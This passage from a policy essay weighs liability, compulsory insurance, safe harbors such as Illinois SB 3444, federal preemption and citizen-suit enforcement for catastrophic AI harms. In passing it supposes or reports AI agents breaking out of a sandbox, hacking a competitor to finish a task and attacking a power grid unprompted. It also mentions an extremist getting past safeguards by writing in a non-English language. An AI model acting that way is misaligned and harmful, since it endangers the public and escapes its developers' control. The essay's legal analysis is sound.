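But a company responds to the risk it thinks it faces, and the RAND paper warns that some developers may dismiss serious risks because of idiosyncratic views. If a $1 trillion disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and the developer believes the chance is one in a million, the developer sees an expected cost of $1 million instead of $1 billion.

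Shavell also asked whether the company could pay for the harm. If it can't, a safety rule works better, because officials can enforce the rule while the company still has money to lose. This is a strong argument against relying on liability to deter catastrophes.

Deterrence also depends on whether victims would sue. After a blackout, many people would have the motive and the means to do so. After the release of an engineered virus, victims might be unable to tell which model, if any, had helped its maker. Some harms give nobody a good claim, and van der Merwe and colleagues cite election interference as an example.

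Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, while regulators have to inspect many companies that would never have hurt anyone. That saving is small for frontier AI, because inspecting a handful of developers would cost little compared with the damage a catastrophic release could cause.

For everyday injuries, such as those from a chatbot's bad medical advice, the tests mostly favor liability. For catastrophes, the developer's inability to pay seems to outweigh its better information, which favors regulation. Shavell thought society should often use both liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree about AI, though they would choose regulation if they could have only one.

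### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to $1 billion to remove the risk. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its expected liability is $50 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the precaution is worth to everyone else. Liability doesn't fully deter such a company, which is called judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages. In general, a developer's expected liability is *p* × min(*H*, *A*), where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *H* the harm and *A* what the developer is worth.

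Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies in other industries take less care when they couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Trout also cites a study of oil and gas drilling in which compulsory insurance helped.

Trout also estimated that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a $20 billion judgment, but that many AI startups plausibly couldn't. Some of these estimates are already out of date. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Trout put at about $2 billion, has since grown more than thirtyfold, so the company could probably survive a $20 billion judgment now. But liability for a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt almost any company in the world.

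Even so, Trout doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't act much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash, because both men believe they are in a race that will decide humanity's future, and because startup founders tend to be overconfident. If that is right, it weakens the case for any penalty that works by changing a developer's expected costs, including the one Weil proposes.

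### Weil's proposal

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Developers would be strictly liable for harm their models cause, and after a smaller accident they would also owe punitive damages for the disaster they risked but didn't cause.

Take the developer whose release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the model causes a smaller accident of the same kind first. Perhaps it shuts down one hospital network and does $100 million in damage. To make the developer face the whole $1 billion in expected harm, the court would set the punitive award at:

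$1 billion ÷ 0.10 = $10 billion

The hospitals would receive $100 million for their own losses and $10 billion for the disaster that might have happened. In general, the second amount is *U*/*q*, where *U* is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for and *q* is the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit.

| Chance of a smaller accident | Punitive award needed | Expected punitive cost to a developer worth $50 billion |
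|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10 percent | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 percent | $100 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1 percent | $1 trillion | $50 million |

If smaller accidents are rare, the award becomes more than the developer can pay. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the developer faces the same $50 million it would have faced without Weil's reform. So the proposal works only if dangerous models usually cause smaller accidents before a catastrophic one.

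In the AXRP interview, Weil says juries should add this sum only when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke out of a sandbox and emptied bank accounts might justify billions, while a chatbot that misquoted an airline's refund policy would justify nothing extra.

Estimating the risk would be difficult. In Weil's example on AXRP, a model has a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American agencies use, the expected cost of the first risk is $1 billion. The expected cost of the second is $80 billion, counting only the 8 billion people alive now. Nearly all of the award would depend on the probability of extinction, which is the number experts disagree about most.

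Weil expects each side to bring its own experts and the jury to choose between them. The jury would use the accident as evidence to estimate the risk the developer should have seen when it released the model. Weil thinks this would work even if juries made large errors, as long as they didn't err consistently in one direction. That may be true over many cases, but there might be only one. If the hospitals' jury believed the chance of disaster was 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion and bankrupt the developer.

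The last part of the proposal is compulsory insurance, which would make a developer start paying for the risk when it buys the policy. Weil says the largest policies cover about $10 billion, or roughly 1,000 deaths. Ordinary damages would apply to harms up to the insurable limit, and punitive damages to the risk of anything larger. If a developer proved it could buy a $100 billion policy, the limit would rise to $100 billion. According to Trout, Weil would have the insurer pay only after the developer had used up its own assets, so that the developer still had a reason to be careful.

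Much of this conflicts with current law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The hospitals' punitive award is 100 times their compensatory damages. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. California also forbids insurers to cover punitive damages, so premiums there couldn't reflect the largest part of the risk.

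The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks* (2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and expanded punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. But it would ease liability for technology demonstrably safer than what it replaces, such as future self-driving cars.

### The critics and Weil's replies

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a short summary of the proposal, says that most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that such a law could pass. Other critics object to using liability at all.

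In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, Kevin Frazier grants that tort law has adapted to new technology before. But the norms of AI development are still forming, and Frazier argues that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. Frazier also fears that differing state rules would hurt small developers most.

Weil replies that strict liability has no rules to comply with, so the states can't impose conflicting ones. A developer has the same incentive everywhere to make its model safe enough to justify the liability. This argument addresses compliance costs but not unpredictability. RAND researchers expect that after a disaster affecting many states, a developer could face expensive suits in many courts, each with different liability rules. Some states might adopt strict liability and others might not.

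The R Street Institute argues that courts would spend years working out who was at fault, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. It says the technology would have changed by the time courts set a precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who are more favorable to liability, also say that a final judgment can take years or even decades and that most cases settle first. But they note that the fear of long litigation can itself make companies more careful.

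Many states partly solve the problem of several defendants with joint and several liability. A victim can collect the whole award from any responsible company, which can then recover the others' shares. This helps the victim, but it also encourages suits against the richest defendant, which Dean Ball complains about. His complaint is less persuasive after a catastrophe than after ordinary misuse by a customer, because the developer's decision to release the model created much of the risk and few of the other companies could pay.

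For everyday commercial uses, Ball would replace lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate, which could also compensate bystanders. In return, developers would get a shield from tort claims. Ball concedes in Hyperdimensional that this wouldn't suit something like an accidental pandemic, but thinks liability wouldn't work well there either, because the costs of such a disaster are so extreme that managers put it out of their minds. Weil's proposal for punitive damages partly addresses this problem, because a 10 percent chance of a $10 billion award is much harder to ignore than a 0.1 percent chance of ruin.

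On innovation, Weil argues that if AI is as valuable as Frazier believes, companies will keep investing in it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. This is probably true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't answer Ramakrishnan's point about particular models whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special liability rules for AI deter businesses from using it and favor large companies. Lyons's examples are the Colorado and New York City rules on discrimination, so they provide little evidence about liability for catastrophes.

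Ramakrishnan raises what seems to be the most serious objection, that liability can punish a developer for learning about its own risks. A developer that studies whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon creates documents that victims can later use in court. Victims would have less evidence if the developer never did the study. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because the public relies on developers to discover these dangers.

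Strict liability reduces a developer's incentive to avoid estimating its own risks, because victims don't have to show what it knew. The punitive damages Weil proposes would restore that incentive, because the developer's own estimate of the chance of disaster would be the best evidence of the risk it should have seen. Its lawyers might therefore advise it not to make one.

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025 about 11 kinds of measures. The experts weren't optimistic about most of them, but considered incentives to find and disclose risks one of the two most promising. A liability rule that discouraged such research would therefore have a real drawback. In an economic model by Chen et al., charging developers more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can leave society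 better off, which supports Weil. But in the same model, liability can't produce the ideal amount of research aimed at extreme risks, and regulation can do better.

### Can insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer prevents enough accidents to offset this effect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, collects cases where insurance reduced harm and cases where it didn't.

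Nuclear power is the best example of insurers working to reduce risk. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium according to what the inspectors find. Car insurers paid for crash tests long before the federal government did, and later lobbied to make airbags mandatory. In one study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30 percent safer.

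Other insurers have mostly helped their clients avoid blame. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information after a breach, which lowers the cost of lawsuits and makes the next breach more likely. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused on teaching them how to avoid lawsuits. Trout argues that insurers are more tempted to help clients avoid blame under negligence, where a good lawyer can defeat a claim, than under strict liability, where preventing the accident is often the only way to avoid paying.

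Insurers do the most to prevent accidents when they have a lot of money at stake in a few policies. They give policies above about $100 million far more attention than small ones. Insurers that specialize in one industry do better at this than general ones, and so do mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure. An insurer that sells many small policies for a new kind of risk usually sets a price, waits for claims and then adjusts the price.

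Insurers can't wait for claims when the risk is a catastrophe, so they usually refuse to cover it. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves most of the economy uninsured against a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Trout therefore thinks the government would have to require coverage, and that whether this did any good would depend on the details.

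Requiring many AI companies to carry perhaps $100 million in insurance would achieve little. Insurers would compete on price and exclude the worst risks, and the largest developers would cover themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require a few major developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, forbid them to use captives, and encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others. Nuclear operators set up a joint safety body only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Trout would like AI developers to set one up before an accident happens.

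This insurance would be expensive. Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10 percent of the coverage each year for such a new risk, compared with at most half a percent for a typical cyber policy. At 10 percent, $20 billion of coverage would cost $2 billion a year. That is about 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent pace, but more than most startups could pay.

Trout estimates that the $20 billion is also roughly the most insurance any company can buy. It would pay for 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. American property and casualty insurers had only about $1.1 trillion in spare capital altogether. For the developer worth $50 billion, adding $20 billion of insurance raises the expected payment from $50 million to $70 million, still far below $1 billion. The case for compulsory insurance therefore depends mainly on the inspections.

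Inspectors can look only for dangers that someone has thought of. Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks and the long Covid lockdowns surprised them. Insurers also struggle to prevent losses that criminals cause deliberately. An insurer might insist on a better sandbox for testing hacking agents, but it would have much more trouble estimating the chance that a stranger uses a released model to design a virus.

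### If the courts do not survive

No liability rule can make anyone pay for a disaster that kills everyone or destroys the legal system. The threat of a judgment also gives a developer almost no additional reason to prevent such a disaster, since its managers would expect to die or lose everything anyway. Weil accepts this and therefore proposes relying on punitive damages for smaller accidents.

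Lawsuits over smaller accidents can deter a catastrophic release only if those accidents happen first and the courts resolve the cases in time. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI settled without a trial after about 15 months. A company could release several new models between an accident and a jury's decision on damages. If the first serious failure is also the worst one, there will have been no smaller case to deter it.

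Having to pay before a disaster can still influence a developer. Trout suggests the government could charge developers premiums for catastrophes that no private insurer will cover, which would amount to a tax on dangerous releases. Officials would then have to estimate how dangerous each model was before anyone had been hurt. One of the main attractions of liability was that they wouldn't have to make that judgment.

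## Should following safety rules protect a developer from lawsuits?

A legislature that adopts safety rules may decide to protect developers who follow them from some liability if a disaster happens anyway. This protection is called a safe harbor, and its merits depend mostly on how strong it is and how hard the rules are to meet. From weakest to strongest, courts could treat compliance as evidence of care, presume that a compliant developer was careful unless the victims prove otherwise, or refuse to hold it liable at all.

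### One attack under three rules

Suppose a developer publishes a safety protocol, follows it and releases a model. An extremist gets around the safeguards by writing in a language other than English, then uses the model to make a chemical weapon that kills 200 people. The developer had tested the safeguards only in English, as its protocol specified. Most other developers test theirs in a dozen languages, which would have cost this developer $2 million. The victims' families sue for negligence.

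If compliance is only evidence of care, the developer tells the jury that it followed its protocol, the families describe what other developers do, and the jury decides. This is the usual American rule. Courts treat most safety statutes as a minimum, so a company can obey one and still be found careless. SB 1047 similarly made a developer's protocol one factor among several.

Plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption of reasonable care matters mainly if the statute makes it hard to rebut, for example by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence. Texas has a presumption for products that meet mandatory federal safety standards. An injured person can overcome it by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. Under a rule like that, the families could argue that testing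 only in English was inadequate, and they would have a decent chance.

Immunity ends the case even if the developer was careless. Most proposals make an exception for intentional or reckless harm, and recklessness means roughly that the developer knew about a serious risk and ignored it. To prove recklessness, the families would need evidence such as an email warning executives that the safeguards failed in other languages. They might never see that evidence, because a judge can dismiss a case before the developer has to hand over its files.

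Suppose that skipping the test raised the chance of such an attack by one percentage point, and that the damages would be $2 billion, or $10 million per death. The expected harm is $20 million, so a $2 million test is well worth running. But the developer's expected liability is only *q* × $20 million, where *q* is the families' chance of winning. The test saves the developer money if *q* is above 10 percent. The chances in this table are invented:

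| Effect of following the protocol | What the families must prove | Chance of winning | Expected cost of skipping the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | Carelessness, as more likely than not | 60 percent | $12 million |
| Presumption of care | Carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence | 30 percent | $6 million |
| Immunity | Intent or recklessness | 5 percent | $1 million |

The presumption halves the developer's expected liability but still leaves it a good reason to run the test, whereas immunity makes skipping the test profitable. If the test cost $8 million, the developer would skip it under the presumption too.

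### The Illinois shield

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have qualified for this protection if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

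The threshold seems backwards, because families could have sued the developer for ordinary negligence if a weapon killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not if it killed 100. The bill also treated similar disasters differently. If a criminal had used a developer's model to write malware that blacked out three states, the developer could still have been liable, because a person directed the attack and the malware isn't one of the listed weapons. But the shield would have applied if the developer's own agent had attacked the grid unprompted, although the developer would be more clearly at fault.

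The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of subjects such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity. It had to cover "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could apparently have written that it wouldn't use any. The developer had to follow the protocol before the release, but the condition didn't clearly apply afterward, when people start trying to get around the safeguards. A developer could also have skipped the documents for a new model that it didn't expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

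A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. Those routes were more demanding because someone outside the company would have checked its work. A developer using the federal route had to certify its agreement to the state attorney general, but the bill set no penalty for lying in the certification. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted, so a developer might have gained immunity from liability in Illinois for a chemical attack by following California's SB 53, which it already had to do.

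Before SB 3444, OpenAI's head of global affairs had sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He proposed that California count following federal and international frameworks as compliance with its own rules, which would spare developers some duplicated paperwork. SB 3444 combined this idea with immunity for developers.

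OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Developers would still have been liable for recklessness and for smaller disasters, so this is a slight overstatement. But the law professors Munis interviewed also thought the bill required very little of developers. Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior said that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter legally when its activities are highly dangerous, whereas the bill would have required proof of intent or recklessness.

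PPC Land (2026) reports that the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, polled people in Illinois and found that 90 percent opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Asking people about exempting companies encourages opposition, but Senator Cunningham was also backing away from the idea. By mid-April he had written that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and that Illinois would keep holding corporations responsible for negligence.

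OpenAI changed its position in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for the bill, told the state senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill to help bring state and national standards together, and had been silent about the safe harbor. But according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The safe harbor was also the bill's central provision, so it is hard to believe OpenAI had no view on it.

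OpenAI changed its position and joined Anthropic in supporting SB 315, the bill that requires outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the shield bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session. SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 that week and the House 110–0 on May 27, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

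Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes his warning against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people". Pritzker was criticizing the industry's resistance to regulation in general, but his words describe SB 3444 well.

Illinois got annual audits with both companies' support and didn't have to give up negligence suits in return. This weakens the argument that developers will accept inspections only in exchange for legal protection, although the low maximum penalty of $3 million probably made the audits easier to accept.

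### Trading inspection for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorize and oversee several private bodies that inspect AI developers. A developer that opts in and meets a "heightened standard of care" would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models, but could still be sued under civil rights and consumer protection laws.

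The inspectors would examine the whole company, because developers now update their models so often that a certificate for one model would soon be out of date. Ball says they might check, among other things, how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards and how the developer monitors for illicit requests. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to do this well.

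A certified developer would have protection in the chemical attack because the extremist misused the model. OpenAI's breakout in July 2026 was different because no customer was involved. The hard cases fall between these two, such as when a customer gives an agent a legitimate task and the agent hacks a competitor to finish it. The customer hasn't obviously misused anything, so the victim would argue that the protection doesn't apply.

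In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill that used a similar idea. Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow, backed it. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private groups, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given a developer a defense in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Connecticut's legislature has taken a more cautious approach. According to Transformer, it passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot program in which independent organizations assess AI systems.

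Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers only when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses an AI tool to serve a client and the tool makes a mistake. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about the model and the instructions that shape its behavior, explain the model's known limits to the professionals who use it, and keep both up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose the protection.

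| Proposal | What the developer must do | Protection | Whom victims could still sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Publish a protocol and follow it before release, or accept certain outside frameworks | Immunity for catastrophes, unless intentional or reckless | The attacker, if there is one |
| Ball's proposal | Pass a private body's inspection | Protection from tort suits over customers' misuse | The customer |
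| SB 813 (California, early version) | Get certification from a private body | A defense in suits over injury and property damage | The developer, if they can overcome the defense |
| RISE Act (federal) | Publish and update information about the model | Immunity for errors in professional use, unless reckless or fraudulent | The professional |

Under the RISE Act, an injured patient could still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance. That makes sense if the doctor can catch the AI tool's mistakes, but it is less fair if the tool knows more than the doctor. After a chemical attack, the victims' families could sue the extremist, who would almost certainly have no money.

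### What the trade is worth

Predictability is an advantage of these proposals. A developer today can't be sure whether a jury will expect it to test safeguards in one language or fifty, and juries in different states may disagree. A certifier could give the developer one answer before release. Legislators could also get inspectors inside companies without writing technical rules themselves.

A safe harbor might also answer Ramakrishnan's objection that liability can punish developers for studying their own risks. If legal protection depends on doing such studies, a developer's lawyers will want them done. This may be the best argument for a safe harbor. A presumption would preserve some of that incentive without protecting a developer that found a danger and did nothing about it.

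A developer will join only if the protection is worth more than it costs. For the developer worth $50 billion, whose release carried $1 billion in expected harm but only $50 million in expected liability, immunity is worth at most $50 million. If the private body required precautions that cost $200 million, the developer would do better to stay out, even if those precautions would prevent most of the expected harm. Some developers might join anyway to impress customers or investors. But a safe harbor can't do much to prevent the disasters that frontier safety laws address, because the developer could never pay for the damage.

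The trade is more useful for everyday injuries, where lawsuits are a more realistic threat. The danger there is that developers will get protection by meeting weak standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and an agency with strict standards risked losing business to a lenient one. Competing AI inspectors would have the same incentive to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. One obvious safeguard is for the government to withdraw an inspector's authorization, but officials would need enough expertise to recognize a lax inspector. They would also need to act before an accident, because by then the developer would already have its protection.

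Standards can also fall behind the technology. With a rebuttable presumption, the families could show that the certifier's test was obsolete by the time the developer released the model, whereas immunity would protect the developer anyway.

The most serious objection to a safe harbor is that it can leave victims with losses that tort law would make a careless developer pay for, to the extent it has the money. Legislators could avoid this by setting up another source of compensation, as they did for vaccines in 1986. A small tax on each dose pays for a federal fund, and injured people can claim from it without proving that anyone was careless.

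Nuclear power is the closer comparison, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a nuclear plant's owner can owe but requires the industry to provide insurance and a shared pool of money for victims. PPC Land reports that this system paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident. SB 3444 would have protected developers more than plant owners are protected, and it would not have required developers to provide insurance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested compulsory insurance as a better step, partly because insurers would have to work out how large the risks are.

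Weil objects to copying the nuclear system directly. Scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, and plant owners have to follow them, but there are no comparable rules for AI. If the government covered the largest AI losses without such rules, developers would have less reason to prevent those losses, and no regulator would require them to.

### When Congress overrides state tort law

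Congress could also protect developers by preempting state law. Tort law is mostly state law, so if Congress displaced it without creating a federal claim, the families would have no law to sue under. Developers would then get the protection SB 3444 offers without having to publish anything.

Small differences in a statute's wording can decide whether federal safety rules block a lawsuit. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued the manufacturer of a balloon catheter that had burst during his heart procedure. Federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement" on medical devices that differed from the federal ones, and the Supreme Court held that this included duties under tort law, so the suit was blocked. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a suit over a death caused by an unguarded boat propeller. The federal boating statute preempted any state "law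 or regulation," which the Court read to mean statutes and regulations, not tort law developed by judges.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of "any law or regulation" regulating AI, with a few exceptions. Plaintiffs could have cited *Sprietsma* to argue that this wording did not cover their negligence claims. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Republicans shortened the moratorium to five years and renamed it a "temporary pause", but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. LawAI considers the moratorium unprecedented because it would have blocked enforcement of so much state law without putting any federal policy in its place.

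The White House tried again in March 2026 with recommendations to Congress that have no legal force. According to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, the White House wants to limit the penalties states can impose on developers when other people break the law using their models. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, similarly protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) also warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

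Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) describes the result as a shield from lawsuits. But Proskauer points out that it would not give full immunity, because states could still enforce generally applicable law. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* adds that laws on child safety, consumer protection and fraud would also remain in force.

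It is unclear what this would mean for the families of the 200 victims. Negligence law applies to everyone, so the exception for generally applicable law should protect their case. Yet they are trying to hold the developer responsible for an extremist's crime, and the White House wants to limit that kind of liability. They could reply that compensation isn't a penalty. That is a good argument for keeping ordinary damages but a weaker one for keeping punitive damages, which exist to punish. Bonta's claim for civil penalties against OpenAI would raise a different question, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and no outsider had misused them.

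In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft with narrower wording. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The families' suit would probably survive, because it relies on a negligence rule that courts developed long before computers and that doesn't target AI. Rhode Island's proposal to hold developers liable for some harms their systems cause unprompted is harder to classify, because supporters would say it targets injuries and a developer would say it targets how companies build models.

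The House draft therefore appears to put fewer tort claims at risk than the White House proposal does. Both would probably displace SB 53. LawAI doubts a court would consider that law generally applicable, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies.

LawAI finds very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means beyond clear cases like SB 53. It gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids using any technology to copy a musician's voice without permission. The text doesn't single out AI, but legislators passed it because of AI. A law might also apply to everyone but burden AI companies much more than others.

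Tort law has similar borderline cases. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, mentions AI but keeps AI companies under the same rules as everybody else. Judges may also develop special rules as they apply negligence law to AI agents, and a developer could argue that a rule used only in AI cases is no longer general. The Unfair Competition Law covers every business in California, but a plaintiff who uses it to enforce SB 53 relies on a statute written for AI developers. If Congress preempted SB 53, that claim would probably fail too.

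A federal law may block tort claims even if it explicitly preserves tort law. Congress once wrote that meeting a federal car safety standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still threw out an injured driver's claim that her car should have had an airbag, by five votes to four, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A developer could make the same argument if a federal agency let companies choose their own safety tests. LawAI expects years of litigation and conflicting rulings over the meaning of "generally applicable". The families could spend their first years in court arguing about what Congress meant, before the court considered why the developer had tested its safeguards only in English.

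## Which enforcement designs deter without creating a veto?

If Congress replaces the state AI laws, it will have to decide again who enforces the rules. An attorney general with sole enforcement power may ignore a skipped test, while letting anyone sue to stop a release would bring CEQA's problems to AI. Legislators in other fields have let private people help enforce a law without controlling the outcome, and some of these arrangements have worked much better than others.

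### What a good design has to do

Deterrence depends on how likely someone is to detect a violation, how large the sanction is, and whether one reluctant official can end the case. That reluctance lowers the chance that a company is sanctioned. If auditors find 80 percent of skipped tests but the attorney general acts on only a tenth of those, the chance of a sanction for skipping a test is 8 percent.

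The risk of a veto depends on how many people can sue, whether they can act before any harm occurs, and whether the remedy halts the release. CEQA suits have so much leverage because they combine all three features. If people can sue only for damages, even millions of them can't hold up a release. An official who can hold one up is a regulator, whom judges can overrule and voters can replace. A legislature can therefore let many people enforce a safety law if it strictly limits when they may sue or what they can win.

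### Citizen suits under the Clean Water Act

The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets citizens sue a factory or sewage plant that exceeds the limits in its pollution permit. Plaintiffs must have a stake, such as fishing downstream, and must give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency. They can't sue if either government is already prosecuting the polluter diligently in court. A winning plaintiff can get an order to obey the permit and recover legal fees. Penalties can exceed $60,000 a day for each violation, but they go to the U.S. Treasury, so plaintiffs don't profit from them.

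These cases are fairly easy to prove because permit holders must measure and report their own discharges. An environmental group can compare the reports with the permit and file suit. A group that wanted to enforce SB 53 this way would have little public evidence to use, because California keeps incident reports confidential and developers don't have to publish a list of the tests they skipped.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), Laidlaw's waste incinerator in South Carolina had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. When environmental groups gave 60 days' notice that they would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 just before the notice period ended. The trial judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and let the groups sue. The judge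 later imposed a penalty of $405,832, and the Supreme Court held that the groups had standing to seek it. But the judge also found that Laidlaw had gained about $1.1 million by not complying, so the penalty was smaller than the gain, at least before legal fees.

A judge doesn't have to shut a polluter down. In 1982, for example, the Supreme Court let the Navy keep dropping bombs into the sea off Vieques, an island in Puerto Rico, while it applied for the permit it lacked. The defendant in a pollution suit is usually an operating plant that can end the dispute by meeting its permit, so the plaintiff has much less leverage than someone who can scare off a construction lender.

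Since *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), citizens can't sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are entirely in the past, a rule that would work badly for AI. A developer could skip a required test, release the model, and run the test only if somebody gave notice of a suit, keeping its head start without owing a penalty. An AI version of the citizen suit would have to allow penalties for past violations.

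### Informers who sue for the government

The False Claims Act lets private informers sue anyone who defrauds the federal government. The informer, often an employee, files the case in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department, which has at least 60 days to investigate and often takes years. The department can take over the case, leave it to the informer, or ask the judge to dismiss it. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The informer gets 15 to 25 percent of the money if the department takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't.

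Whistleblowers filed 979 suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2024. The government recovered more than $2.9 billion under the act that year, about $2.4 billion of it from cases whistleblowers had started. The Justice Department takes over about a quarter of whistleblower cases, and those produce most of the money. It seldom asks judges to dismiss the others, although the Supreme Court ruled in *Polansky* (2023) that judges should nearly always grant such requests.

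The act also prevents the problem the port of Oakland had. Once one informer has sued, nobody else can bring a case based on the same facts, and settling the claim ends the matter because the claim belongs to the government.

The False Claims Act might already cover a few AI cases. If a developer sold a model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the required safety tests, an employee could sue under the act, as long as the tests mattered to the agency's decision to pay. But the act covers fraud against the government, not danger to the public. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida also ruled that informers who sue under the act exercise executive power without a proper appointment. A new federal law modeled on the act would face the same constitutional challenge, but a state law wouldn't.

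### Why paying private enforcers can go too far

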